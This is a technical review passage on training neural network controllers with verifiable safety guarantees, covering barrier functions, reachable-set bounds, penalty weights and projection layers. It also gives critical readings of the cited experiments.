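Training with a fixed barrier can reject a safe controller. If a trajectory briefly leaves the ellipse and returns without reaching an unsafe state, the controller may be safe, but it fails the condition for that B. If the barrier is trained alongside the controller, its shape can change to fit the trajectories.

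Zhao, Zeng and colleagues use one network for the controller and another for B. Their loss is a weighted sum of three hinges over sampled states:

- max(0, B(x) + ε₁) at initial states,
- max(0, ε₂ − B(x)) at unsafe states,
- max(0, Ḃ(x) + ε₃) at states where |B(x)| ≤ ε₄.

The last hinge term covers a narrow band around the boundary because samples rarely fall exactly on it. Only this term depends on the controller. Ḃ uses the velocity at a single state, so its gradient with respect to the controller can be computed without differentiating through a rollout. This avoids the long product of Jacobians that can make gradients explode or vanish.

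Gradient descent can also lower the last hinge term by moving the boundary of B. This is harmless because any B that meets the three conditions everywhere is a valid proof. The similar shortcut that arises when a controller and a model share a loss is harmful.

Because the band is narrow, the loss can be zero without any test of the boundary condition. Multiplying B by 1,000 leaves its boundary in place but makes the band 1,000 times thinner. If no sample falls inside the band, the last hinge is zero whatever the controller does, and a failure would show up only in the later verification.

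After training reaches zero loss, the solver iSAT3 checks the conditions at all states. If the check fails, Zhao, Zeng and colleagues raise the tolerances and continue training instead of adding counterexamples. Their first controller for Dubins' car, trained with the tolerance ε₃ set to 0, failed verification, which succeeded after they raised ε₃ to 0.01.

Larger tolerances do not always help. If the system moves fast, Ḃ can be strongly negative even when the trajectory crosses the boundary at a shallow angle, and a small error in the solver's approximation of ∇B can then prevent a proof. For the bicycle and the academic model, the loss therefore includes another hinge term on Ḃ divided by the lengths of ∇B and ẋ, a quotient that depends only on the angle between the two vectors.

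The method produced verified controllers for all five test systems, none of which had more than three state variables. Each controller had one hidden layer of five units. On the academic model, training took 891 seconds on average and the final proof took 6,071 seconds. Deshmukh and colleagues needed at most 1,745 seconds in total for that model, but they supplied the barrier themselves and used a different solver.

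Because the basic loss has no performance term, the first verified car controller settled far from the path, though it stayed within the safety limit of 5 units from it. Raising ε₂ to 0.8 reduced the error to a little over 0.5, and adding terms that reward coming to rest on the path removed most of the remaining error.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete use a similar loss in discrete time, with a hinge on B(x′) − (1 − α)B(x) + δ. They first train B only to separate the safe samples from the unsafe ones, then add the hinge that involves the controller. They claim that a stationary point of the loss satisfies every sampled constraint if the penalty weights are high enough. This claim is too strong for neural networks, whose losses can have local minima that violate the constraints.

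They also show that a finite set of samples can prove the condition everywhere, given bounds on how sharply B and the closed loop can change. The samples must be dense near the boundary but can be sparser inside, where B can rise further before a trajectory leaves the region. For example, suppose α = 0.5, δ = 0.01, and neither B nor the next state can change faster than the current state does. To prove that trajectories stay in the region, every state near the boundary must be within 0.01 of a sample. Where B is −0.2 or lower, a distance of 0.11 is enough.

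Instead of training the controller and barrier together, *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) trains a model of the system, then a controller, then a barrier, freezing each before training the next. According to the paper, the objectives then do not compete and each part can be checked separately. However, the barrier can't guide the controller's training, so the method has to enforce safety at run time. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) also describes joint learning and formal certification as still difficult.

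### When zero loss is a proof

Recent methods penalise a bound that covers many states at once, so the loss itself serves as a proof. The strongest result for joint learning comes from Kong and colleagues (February 2026). Their systems move in continuous time under random noise, so the certificate limits the probability of failure. The certificate is a nonnegative function V that is at most 1 at the initial states, is at least β at the unsafe states, and falls on average everywhere else outside the goal. Since V starts at 1 or less and tends to fall, the probability that it ever reaches β is at most 1/β. With β = 20, the system reaches the goal safely with a probability of at least 95%.

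Training divides the state space into cells and computes upper and lower bounds on V and its expected rate of change in each cell. The loss applies a hinge to the worst value that the bounds allow, so zero loss means that the conditions hold at every state in every cell. The gradient of the loss trains both networks. Because the bounds are loose in large cells, training regularly splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

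All four joint experiments reached the 95% guarantee:

| System | State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 3,944 | 5 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | 1,681 | 6 minutes |
| Lorenz system, which is chaotic | 3 | 68,502 | 4 hours |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 167,411 | 23 hours |

The guarantees are stronger than those of the earlier joint methods because they allow for noise and need no separate verifier. But the systems still have at most three state variables. With a given controller, the same method certified a system with five variables in about 32 hours.

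For larger systems, Kong and colleagues check the conditions at up to a million random states and adjust only the last layer of V. This took about 94 seconds with ten state variables. Without the adjustment, at least one sampled state violated a condition in every case, so the initial training had not produced a valid certificate. Even with the adjustment, the conditions may fail in a very small region, in which case the certificate doesn't guarantee the stated probability for the system.

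*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) compares bound-based training with FOSSIL, a tool that retrains on counterexamples. The systems had no controller to train, so each method only had to find a barrier. The bound-based method succeeded in all ten runs on each of 13 benchmarks. FOSSIL succeeded in 70% of runs on a system with six variables and 80% on one with eight. On the eight-variable system, FOSSIL needed about 17 rounds of training and verification and took 48 seconds on average, compared with 1 second for the bound-based method.

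However, FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 benchmarks, including one that it solved in 0.1 seconds while the bound-based method took 19 seconds. The perfect success rate also depends on choosing a suitable network and cell-splitting scheme for each benchmark. On one three-variable system, the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across the settings Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, suggests combining the two approaches by adding a counterexample penalty to a bound-based loss. Dividing the state space into cells also makes the search for counterexamples more efficient.

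Certification at a much larger scale is possible if the system is monotone, meaning that increasing any state variable never lowers the next state. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* reports certificates for two such systems, a traffic network with 1,000 state variables and an oscillator network with 13,659. If B is monotone too, its highest next value over a box of states comes from the box's top corner, so one simulator query covers the whole box. The cart has this property, which is why checking x = 0.8 was enough.

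The unsafe set has to fit the same ordering, so if a state is unsafe, every state with equal or higher values must be unsafe too. Congestion on a road network can meet this requirement, since more traffic is never safer. A robot between two walls does not, because increasing its position moves it away from one wall and towards the other.

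## Penalising whole sets of trajectories

Training can also follow a box of initial states forward in time and penalise any part of it that enters the unsafe set. This covers every state in the box without a barrier certificate. The exact reachable set of a neural closed loop is usually too hard to compute, so these methods compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the over-approximation stays outside the unsafe set, so does every trajectory that starts in the box.

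### Pushing a box through the closed loop

A box gives each state variable a lower and an upper limit, and interval arithmetic carries these limits through the network layer by layer. A layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products and a bias, and applies an activation function such as ReLU. Multiplying by a positive weight keeps the upper and lower limits in order, while multiplying by a negative weight swaps them. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so applying it to both limits gives the limits of its output. The same method then carries the resulting range of control inputs through the system's equations.

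The cart's controller is a network with one linear unit, whose weight is −0.5 and whose bias is 0.5θ. If θ = 0.8 and the cart starts in [0, 0.5], the control input 0.4 − 0.5x lies between 0.15 and 0.4. Adding these bounds to the bounds on x gives [0 + 0.15, 0.5 + 0.4], or [0.15, 0.9], for the next position. This box crosses the limit of 0.8, but the cart doesn't, because its next position is 0.4 + 0.5x, which lies in [0.4, 0.65].

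The extra width comes from treating x and u as independent. The upper limit of 0.9 combines x = 0.5 with u = 0.4, although the controller outputs 0.4 only at x = 0. The next step starts from a box that is too wide, so the error compounds.

| Step | Positions the cart can reach | Interval box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| 1 | [0.4, 0.65] | [0.15, 0.9] |
| 2 | [0.6, 0.725] | [0.1, 1.225] |
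| 3 | [0.7, 0.763] | [−0.113, 1.575] |

The true width halves at each step, while the box's width grows by half. After ten steps, the cart's possible positions span 0.0005 and the box spans 28.8. Bounds can also grow far too wide on realistic systems. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) ran an interval-based tool on a quadrotor over a horizon of ten, and it returned infinite bounds in up to 95% of cases.

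Splitting the initial box reduces the error. Interval arithmetic maps [0, 0.25] to [0.275, 0.65] and [0.25, 0.5] to [0.4, 0.775], and both output intervals are below 0.8.

Another remedy is to bound the result above and below by linear functions of the state instead of by numbers. For the cart, the control input stays in the form 0.4 − 0.5x, so the two x terms combine into 0.5x and the answer is exact. CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, encloses each activation function between two straight lines, which adds some error. For inputs between −1 and 1, for example, the lowest line above a ReLU is 0.5 too high at zero.

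Even linear bounds become loose if the software converts them to a box after every step. Suppose a system rotates a square by 45° per step. Each time the software draws the smallest upright box around the rotated shape, the sides become 1.41 times as long. After eight steps the original square is back where it started, but the sides of the box are 16 times as long. Shen and Chou avoid much of this error by carrying a linear function plus an error interval, called a linear Taylor model, from one step to the next.

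### Differentiating the bounds

Software computes the limits of each box from the network's weights by multiplying, adding, and taking maxima and minima. The limits therefore have derivatives with respect to the weights, except at isolated kinks. On the cart, the upper limit after one interval step is 0.5 + 0.5θ, so its derivative with respect to θ is 0.5. Backpropagation computes these derivatives as it does for a rollout.

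This is the gradient of the bound, which can differ from the gradient of the true reachable set. With a strong penalty on the cart's interval box after one step, training would lower θ to 0.6, even though 0.8 is safe.

An earlier method estimated the gradient numerically, from repeated reachable-set computations. Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, timed it against backpropagation on the Van der Pol oscillator. Training took 187.6 seconds with numerical gradients and 44.5 with backpropagation. The gap probably grows with network size. For the next network they trained, changing one parameter at a time would take 1,170 extra reachable-set computations per update.

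### A loss made of boxes

In each training iteration, Chaudhury and colleagues use CROWN to compute one box per time step, evaluate the loss on the boxes, and update the network. They use no simulated trajectories and no reward. The loss is a weighted sum of terms, each of which adds up a quantity over the time steps:

- Overlap is the volume that the box shares with a region around an obstacle or the goal. The shared length in each dimension is the smaller upper limit minus the larger lower limit, or zero if that is negative, and the product of these lengths is the volume.
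- Distance to the goal is measured from the centre of the box.
- Volume is the product of the box's widths.
- Invariance, which applies only from a chosen step onwards, is how far the limits of the box move from one step to the next.

The invariance term encourages a box whose successor lies inside it. The system can never leave such a box, so this one check covers all later steps. For the cart with θ = 0.8, [0, 0.8] is such a box, since its successor is [0.4, 0.8]. The term is stricter than the proof requires because it also penalises a box for shrinking.

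Because training minimises the loss, obstacle overlap needs a positive weight and goal overlap a negative one, but some of the weights printed in the paper have the wrong sign. The goal weights of −15 in the comparison of volume weights and −50 in the quadrotor test are correctly negative. The main unicycle test, however, has −15 for obstacles and 20 for the goal, which would reward collisions and penalise arriving. The invariance test correctly has 20 for obstacles, but its goal weight of 15 should be negative. The unicycle did learn to avoid the obstacles, so the two weights in the main test are probably swapped, but it is unclear from the paper which signs the experiments used.

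The unicycle is a vehicle described by its position and heading. It started within 0.1 of a given state and had to reach a goal past two obstacles in 24 steps. Chaudhury and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 16, 32 and 16 units, and both the sampled trajectories and the boxes avoided the obstacles. They also trained an affine controller (a linear function of the state plus a constant). Its sampled trajectories were safe, but its boxes hit an obstacle. Numerical gradients did not work well on this task, but the loss used with them was slightly different, so the comparison isn't exact.

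The quadrotor model had six state variables, three for position and three for velocity, and omitted the aircraft's rotation. The initial box was one unit wide in every variable. After 3,000 training iterations, the boxes touched neither obstacle in any of the 20 steps.

In a separate unicycle test with a large weight on invariance, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22. This proves that the vehicle stays in the box from step 22 onwards, but not that it stays at the goal, because the box was about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, while the goal region was a square with sides of 1 unit.

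### Zero overlap and the overlap that remains

If the obstacle overlap is zero at every step, every trajectory from the initial box avoids the obstacles at those steps. The proof holds beyond the horizon only if some box contains the next step's box. It covers motion between steps only if the bounds also cover that motion. Shen and Chou's continuous-time bounds do, because they enclose the whole trajectory over each short interval.

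A positive overlap doesn't prove that the controller is unsafe. The cart's interval box overlaps the unsafe set by 0.1 after one step, although no trajectory reaches that set. The affine unicycle controller may also be safe despite its overlap, and a tighter verifier or a split initial box might have proved it.

Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, use the remaining overlap as a bound on how badly the controller can fail. Their robot is a rectangle that moves and turns in a space with two rooms and a corridor. The method has four stages:

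1. Train a controller to imitate 500 safe trajectories from a path planner.
2. Divide the safe positions and orientations into cells. Some cells at the edge also contain unsafe states.
3. Use interval arithmetic to compute a box containing every state that the robot can reach from each cell in one step. Split cells whose boxes extend too far into the unsafe set, and merge cells that don't need to be small.
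4. Penalise the part of each box outside the safe cells, update the network, and repeat from stage 3 with a slightly higher penalty weight.

The penalty for a cell is the squared difference between the cube root of its box's volume and the cube root of the volume of the part of the box inside safe cells. The cube roots keep the penalty on a thin box from vanishing too fast. If every box lay inside the safe cells, the robot could never leave them, so the controller would be safe for all time.

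None of the three networks reached that point in 50 rounds.

| Hidden layers | Smallest cell | Unsafe volume | Cells with possible violations | Loss without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 m | −84.6% | −31.6% | +7.2% |
| 3 | 0.25 m | −54.4% | −15.3% | +5.6% |
| 2 | 0.1 m | −30.9% | −9.5% | +7.4% |

The final penalty weights also differed, so the table does not isolate the effect of the cells or the network. Splitting cells only where necessary saved a good deal of computation. The first network needed 6,990 cells after the initial refinement, while a uniform division would have needed at least 14,000.

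Vlantis and colleagues claim that the remaining volume bounds the volume of initial states from which the robot may leave the safe set. This isn't true in general, because each box covers only one step. With θ = 0.81, the cart's safe positions [0, 0.8] lead to [0.405, 0.805], which overlaps the unsafe positions by 0.005. But the cart eventually crosses the limit from all of its safe positions, and it settles 0.01 past the limit, twice the overlap. The remaining overlap limits how far the system can get in its first step out of the safe set, but not how many initial states lead to a violation or how far the system goes afterwards.

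### Overlaps without a gradient

Like a hinge, an overlap penalty has zero gradient when the sets don't touch. The goal overlap therefore gives no gradient for moving a distant box towards the goal, which is why Chaudhury and colleagues also penalise the distance to the goal. If the whole box lies inside an obstacle, moving it slightly doesn't change the overlap either, and training can lower the penalty only by shrinking the box.

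The quadrotor penalty replaces the obstacle overlap with squared hinges on the distance between the obstacle's centre and the nearest point of the box. One of these hinges starts 1 unit outside the obstacle, so it corrects a box before a collision. But if the box is large enough to contain the obstacle's centre, the nearest point is the centre itself, so the penalty stays at its maximum and has no useful gradient. This is most likely early in training, when the bounds are often loose.

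Chung and Kousik (2025), in *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis*, measure the factor r by which the input set would have to be scaled for its image to just touch the unsafe set. The input set is safe when r is above 1, and the loss is 1 − r.

On the cart's first step, θ = 1 takes [0, 0.5] to [0.5, 0.75]. The overlap with the unsafe set is zero, and so is its gradient. The scaling factor is 1.4, because the initial interval could grow by 40% around its midpoint before any starting position in it led to the limit. At θ = 1.2 the factor is 0.6. It falls by 4 for every unit increase in θ on both sides of the limit, so its gradient is never zero.

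One method computes the exact image of a set under a ReLU network, even if the set isn't convex. It represents the image as a hybrid zonotope, a set defined by linear equations in which some coefficients vary continuously and others must be −1 or 1. The two-valued coefficients record whether each ReLU is on or off.

These coefficients make the exact r hard to differentiate, since a small change in the weights may not change the solution. Chung and Kousik therefore let the coefficients vary continuously during training, which turns the calculation into a linear program with a small logarithmic barrier. If the barrier is small enough, the approximate r never exceeds the exact r, so a value above 1 still proves safety. They also run the exact check every five updates and stop training when it passes, which usually happens before the approximate r rises above 1.

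Chung and Kousik tested the method on networks with two inputs and two outputs, whose image initially overlapped an unsafe square. Training made all of them safe. This took 0.08 seconds with 10 hidden units, 11 seconds with 120 and 48 seconds with 240. Each update was about ten times slower with 240 units than with 120. This benchmark has no closed loop, but they also trained a controller that keeps an affine system inside a non-convex set.

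### Shaping the controller to suit the verifier

A volume penalty favours controllers for which the verifier's bounds are tight. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two unicycle controllers with volume weights of 4 and 0.05. The sampled trajectories were almost identical, but the CROWN boxes were much tighter with the larger weight. They show this in a pair of plots but do not measure the tightness. If the result holds more widely, the penalty would make it practical to run a fast verifier while the vehicle is moving.

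The penalty's effect on the controller depends on the verifier. Suppose the strength of the cart's response, k ≥ 0, is also trainable, so that u = k(θ − x). The true width of the reachable set is multiplied by |1 − k| at each step, so k = 0.5 halves it. The width of the interval box is multiplied by 1 + k. A penalty on the box's width would therefore reduce k to 0, and the cart would never move. With exact linear bounds, the same penalty would raise k to 1, which takes the cart to its set point in one step.

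The product of the widths is also hard to minimise when there are many state variables. With twelve variables, the product is 10⁻¹² if every width is 0.1 and 10¹² if every width is 10. Shen and Chou instead add up the widths over all variables and steps, and penalise log(1 + total width). They lengthen the horizon gradually and start with a larger initial box than they need in the end, which makes training more stable.

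Shen and Chou trained controllers for a robot that pushes a T-shaped block (five state variables) and for a quadrotor (12). Both controllers learned to imitate an existing one, with the width penalty added to the loss. Across 1,000 random initial boxes, the penalty made tracking only slightly worse and the bounds substantially tighter. The penalty does not include an unsafe set, so it only makes a later safety proof easier, and even a very small value does not prove that the controller is safe.

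The bounds were still loose over long horizons. At the original horizon, the median volume of the quadrotor's bounds was 1.9 times the volume that sampled trajectories reached. At five times that horizon, the ratio was 18.6, excluding the 42% of runs with infinite bounds. Splitting the ranges of the three orientation angles to make eight boxes lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite bounds to 24%.

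Splitting becomes impractical in high dimensions. Halving the range of every variable creates 4,096 boxes for this quadrotor and about a trillion for a system with 40 variables. Shen and Chou tested a ten-joint arm with 40 state variables. Using 512 boxes reduced the width of the bounds on its hand's horizontal position only from 0.84 to 0.74, while sampled trajectories spanned 0.48.

The number of variables matters less if the bounds are tight without splitting. For six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables in total, computing the bounds over 100 steps took 0.2 seconds. The position bounds were on average 1.37 times as wide as the sampled range. Shen and Chou did not train a controller for this system.

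### Aiming for sets computed in advance

Training can also use a fixed sequence of sets as targets, which avoids computing new reachable sets at every update. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* works backward from the end of a planned trajectory. For each time step, it computes a set of safe states from which some permitted input leads into the next set, whatever the disturbance. These sets are under-approximations, so they may leave out some suitable states but contain no unsuitable ones.

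Training then fits a separate network for each time step, using 70 sampled states. Let d be the distance from the predicted next state to the centre of the next set, scaled so that d = 1 at the edge. The penalty is

d + 0.1·e^(max(0, d − 1)).

The penalty's slope is 1 inside the set and rises only to 1.1 just outside. The penalty therefore mostly pulls states towards the centre and barely distinguishes a state just outside the edge from one just inside. Since each network predicts only one step ahead, there is no long product of Jacobians, and loose bounds do not accumulate. However, the controller works only near one planned trajectory.

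The test system was a Dubins' car with three state variables, and training took seven to nine minutes for each of three planned trajectories. All 1,000 test rollouts for each trajectory reached the target safely. For one trajectory, another 3,000 rollouts from initial sets enlarged by 10%, 20% and 30% also did. The paper claims a statistical guarantee of 99.9% success probability, but this is an average over possible test sets. At 99% confidence, 1,000 successes support a claim of about 99.5%.

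### Model error and camera images

Reachable sets can include model errors of unknown size if those errors have a known bound. For the cart on a sloping track, suppose the designer knows only that the slope adds between 0 and 0.02 to each movement. Adding this interval at every step makes the upper limit approach θ + 0.04, so the overlap is zero at all steps only if θ is at most 0.76. But if the slope adds 0.03, a cart with θ = 0.76 settles at 0.82 and the proof is no longer valid.

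The error of a learned model is harder to bound. Shen and Chou's guarantees apply only to the model they use, and for the block-pushing task that model is a neural network. They suggest estimating the model's error from data and enlarging the sets accordingly.

A controller that uses a camera also needs a model of what the camera will see. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a second network to generate an image from the vehicle's state and ten random numbers, which represent variations such as lighting. They then bound the vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane over K steps, for every possible value of the random numbers. The safety loss is

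(|upper bound| + |lower bound|) / (K − 1).

Another term keeps the controller close to one that already drives well. The safety loss doesn't include the width of the lane, so it can stay positive for a controller that the verifier has proved safe. Ma and colleagues train more often on the starts with the highest loss and gradually lengthen the horizon.

Experiments tested the method on a simulated taxiing aircraft, a simulated car and a physical car at one-tenth scale. The controllers drove about as well as those from three other methods and had higher guaranteed probabilities of staying in the lane. These probabilities come from verifying 2,000 sampled starts and applying Hoeffding's inequality. At 99% confidence, the guaranteed probability can't exceed 96.4%, even if the verifier proves every sampled start safe.

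The guarantee also assumes that, for any real image, some choice of the ten numbers produces an image within distance ε of it. Ma and colleagues do not report a measured value of ε. The images are greyscale and 8 by 16 pixels. The generator for the physical car was adapted from the simulator's with only 400 photographs. A shadow or reflection that the generator can't reproduce could therefore lead the car out of its lane even if the verifier had proved every sampled start safe.

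## What the penalty does to the learned controller

Depending on the penalty's shape and weight, the trained controller may operate at the limit with no margin, exceed the limit slightly to improve performance, or become too cautious to do its task well. It may also incur a low penalty on trajectories that violate the specification.

### One robot, seven penalty weights

Giacomelli, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Performance Boosting Control for Nonlinear Systems*, trained the same network at each of seven penalty weights. A simulated robot has to travel from near (2, 2) to the origin, around a circular obstacle, at no more than 0.5 m/s along either axis. A simple controller already pulls the robot towards the origin, and the network adds a correction. The architecture keeps the closed loop stable whatever the parameters are, even if training goes badly.

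Random noise disturbs the robot at every step. Training used 8 scenarios, each about 250 steps long with its own start and noise, and testing used 50 scenarios.

If d(t) is the margin below a speed limit at step t, the penalty for that limit is

λ · max(0, 0.8·d(t) − d(t+1)).

The penalty is zero as long as the margin shrinks by no more than 20% per step. Mulagaleti and Del Prete impose this kind of condition on a barrier function.

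| Training method | Performance cost | Collision loss | Speed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 241.8 | 8.6 | 1,218.3 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 252.8 | 6.0 | 902.8 |
| Penalty, λ = 100 | 376.6 | 77.7 | 18.93 |
| Penalty, λ = 1,000 | 413.9 | 21.8 | 5.56 |
| Penalty, λ = 10,000 | 456.9 | 15.4 | 5.20 |
| Penalty, λ = 100,000 | 486.6 | 79.8 | 2.99 |
| Penalty, λ = 1,000,000 | 512.0 | 351.9 | 0.75 |
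| ADMM-PB | 469.8 | 53.9 | 0.39 |

The performance cost is low if the robot reaches the origin quickly and with little effort. The collision loss penalises coming too close to the obstacle. The last column is the sum of the squared excess speeds over all test scenarios and steps. ADMM-PB, the paper's own method, replaces the speed penalty.

### Violations accepted for performance

With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the controller has the lowest performance cost and the largest speed violation. Raising λ to 10,000 cuts the violation by 99.6% but increases the performance cost by 89%. Most of the reduction in violation comes between λ = 10 and λ = 100. Between 1,000 and 10,000, the violation falls by only 6% while the performance cost rises by 10%.

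On the cart, a hinge penalty removed the violation completely above a finite weight, but here some violation remains even at a weight of one million, partly because of noise. When noise determines whether a rollout exceeds the limit, the average slope of a hinge penalty with weight λ is λ times the share of rollouts that exceed the limit. Training settles where this slope equals the slope of the performance cost, s, so that share is s/λ.

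For the cart, s is about 0.4 at the limit. If the cart's final position is slightly noisy, a weight of 4 would leave about 10% of rollouts over the limit, and a weight of 40 about 1%. Gaussian noise has no upper bound, so no finite weight reduces the share to zero. The small number of training scenarios may also contribute to violations, because the 50 test scenarios contain starts and disturbances that were not in the training set.

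### No reserve at the limit

A hinge penalty is flat on the safe side of the limit, so the controller keeps no margin if going faster improves performance. The penalty in the robot experiment applies before the robot reaches the limit, but only when the margin shrinks quickly, so a robot that holds its speed at exactly 0.5 m/s incurs no penalty. Giacomelli and colleagues found that the controller trained with λ = 100 ran closer to the speed limit early in the test than the ADMM-PB controller, and violated it more.

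The noise in each step has a standard deviation of 0.005 m/s. If this were the only error, a robot with a target speed of exactly 0.5 m/s would be too fast in half of its steps. Lowering the target to 0.485 m/s would reduce this to about one step in 740. Tightening the training limit by 3% could therefore provide a useful margin with little loss of speed.

### Excessive caution

At a penalty weight of one million, the performance cost is more than twice as high as at a weight of 1, because the robot approaches the origin more slowly. It is slower partly because of the penalty's form. A robot at rest has a margin of 0.5 m/s below the speed limit, but it is penalized if it exceeds 0.1 m/s in the next step.

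The controller trained with the highest weight on the speed penalty was the only one that hit the obstacle in testing. The obstacle term in the loss has a weight of 10, so the speed penalty probably outweighed it. A very large weight on one constraint can therefore make the controller worse at satisfying another.

None of the controllers stood still, and the stability guarantee rules out the robot stopping permanently away from the origin. The experiment therefore has no case like the calculated example in which a cart under a barrier penalty never moved.

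### A good score for an unsafe trajectory

Smoothed robustness gave the clearest measured case of a misleading score when it classified an arm inside the forbidden zone as safe. The speed penalty can similarly understate a violation. Once the robot is over the limit, it incurs no further penalty as long as its excess speed shrinks by at least 20% per step. An excess of 0.1 m/s could therefore fall to 0.08, then 0.064 and so on, without further penalty. Even a constant excess of 0.1 m/s adds only 0.02 per step, a fifth of what an ordinary hinge penalty would add.

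Giacomelli and colleagues were right to measure the violations separately, but they do not report the penalty's value alongside them, so their results do not show whether training exploited this gap.

### Applying the limits to a copy of the trajectory

ADMM-PB uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a relative of the augmented Lagrangian. It keeps a copy of every training trajectory and applies the limits to the copy. Each round has three steps:

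1. Update the network to reduce the performance cost plus a squared penalty on the gap between each rollout and its copy. A multiplier for each time step shifts the target.
2. Replace each copy with the nearest trajectory within the limits. For the speed limit, this only means clipping every speed to between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s, because the copy does not have to obey the system's equations.
3. Add the remaining gap at each time step to that step's multiplier.

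On the cart, with a coefficient of 1 on the squared gap, the violation halves each round, as it did with an ordinary multiplier. Giacomelli and colleagues have no proof that the method converges for neural controllers. The method also requires the limits to form a convex set. The space around an obstacle isn't convex, so they kept obstacle avoidance as a penalty in the loss.

ADMM-PB beat the penalties with the two highest weights on all three measures in the table. Compared with the penalty at λ = 10,000, its speed violation was one-thirteenth as large and its performance cost was only 3% higher, but its collision loss was 3.5 times as high. The training objective, which is the performance cost plus ten times the collision loss, comes to 1,009 for ADMM-PB and 611 for that penalty. The paper's summary score multiplies the speed violation by the performance cost and omits the collision loss.

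However, the collision figures are hard to interpret. The printed formula for the collision loss rises with distance from the obstacle's centre and could not produce a value of 351.9 in 250 steps. It is probably missing a reciprocal.

Giacomelli and colleagues also claim that their method, ADMM-PB, trains more smoothly than the penalties, based on the sum of all changes in the training loss. This sum is 0.7 for ADMM-PB and ranges from 1.1 to 130 for the penalties. But the loss in the penalty runs includes the penalty multiplied by its weight λ, so the same change in speed counts a million times as much at the highest weight as at the lowest. The loss for ADMM-PB leaves out its constraint terms. The sums are therefore weak evidence about which method trains more smoothly.

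The comparison was fair in that every run used the same architecture and 6,900 gradient updates. However, the search over seven weights was coarse, and the penalty runs used a constant learning rate, while ADMM-PB used one that decreased over time. A constant rate is a disadvantage for a hinge penalty because the hinge has a kink. The paper reports one result per weight, with no repeated seeds. The collision loss rises and falls as λ increases, which suggests that chance had a considerable effect.

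ADMM-PB also needs tuning. Giacomelli and colleagues tried 107 combinations of its settings in a sensitivity study and found that the results depended most on how fast the coefficient on the gap grows and how fast the learning rate falls.

In a second experiment, on three connected water tanks, they chose the best of five penalty weights on validation data and then continued training with ADMM-PB. Over 20 test scenarios, the penalty term fell by about 20% and the performance cost by 0.27%. The pump's voltage stayed within its limits but still changed too quickly at the start. The penalty term as printed is at least 0.1 per step even when the controller meets every limit, so the 20% drop does not directly measure the reduction in violations.

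### Building the limits into the network

A network can also have a final layer that outputs only permitted control inputs. *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (Tabas and Zhang, 2022) compares a penalty with two such layers. The test system had three state variables, two control inputs and bounded disturbances, and each network planned five steps ahead.

The first layer is a projection, which replaces a forbidden output with the nearest permitted one. Suppose a network chooses the cart's movement directly. From position 0.5, the cart can move forward by at most 0.3, so outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 both become 0.3. A small change in either output has no effect on the movement, so the gradient is zero.

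Tabas and Zhang's own layer, the gauge map, avoids this. It starts from an input known to be safe and rescales the network's output range to fit the permitted set around that input. If the cart is at 0.5 and must stay between 0 and 0.8, its permitted movements run from −0.5 to 0.3, and standing still is safe. A network output of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, becomes a movement of 0.15, and −0.5 becomes −0.25. Different outputs always give different movements, so the gradient does not vanish.

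| Layer | Cost above the optimum | Time per solution |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge map | 0.7% | 1.5 ms |
| Projection | 1.0% | 24 ms |

The projection is slower because it solves an optimisation problem for every output, while the gauge map uses a short formula. Both need linear dynamics, linear constraints, a bound on the disturbance and a set in which some controller can always keep the system. The gauge map also needs a rule that supplies a strictly safe input for every state, and a single linear function was enough in this test.

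Tabas and Zhang provide almost no evidence about how safe their penalty network was. They trained it with a hinge penalty on the state limits, but report neither the penalty weight nor the network's violations. For each method, they searched 30 combinations of network width, batch size and learning rate, but did not include the penalty weight in the search. They also picked the best combination by a score that ignores violations, which may have favoured penalty networks that broke the limits. They tested on 100 trajectories but do not report repeated training runs. The earlier comparison by Zhao and colleagues was more informative because it used five training runs and measured the violation rate, but it also used only one penalty weight.

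### ShardNet and safe sets with several pieces

A projection works well when the permitted inputs form one convex set. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, they may form several separate pieces. Chung and Kousik (2026), in *ShardNet*, project the output onto one of these pieces:

1. Before training, compute every combination of state and input that leads to a safe next state. The result is a collection of polyhedra, shapes with flat faces.
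2. At run time, insert the current state, which leaves a collection of permitted inputs.
3. Use a second network to estimate the distance from the controller's proposed input to each piece.
4. If the proposed input is not permitted, project it onto the piece with the smallest estimated distance.

If the second network picks the wrong piece, the input changes more than necessary but is still safe. The controller is therefore safe from the first training step onwards.

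The test system was a double integrator, with acceleration as its input and position and velocity as its states. The controller had to imitate a simple linear control law while keeping the state in a non-convex safe set. Ordinary training reached an imitation loss of 0.000008 but left many safety violations. Retraining with the same group's earlier hybrid-zonotope method removed the violations but raised the loss to 0.8. ShardNet also removed them, with a loss of 0.3.

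Training through the layer may have contributed little to this result. The unsafe network already imitated the target almost perfectly, and a projection makes the smallest change that restores safety. Adding the layer to that network after training should therefore have given about the same loss. ShardNet also used a second network, whereas the retrained controller had only three hidden units. Chung and Kousik report one result per method and did not test a rollout penalty.

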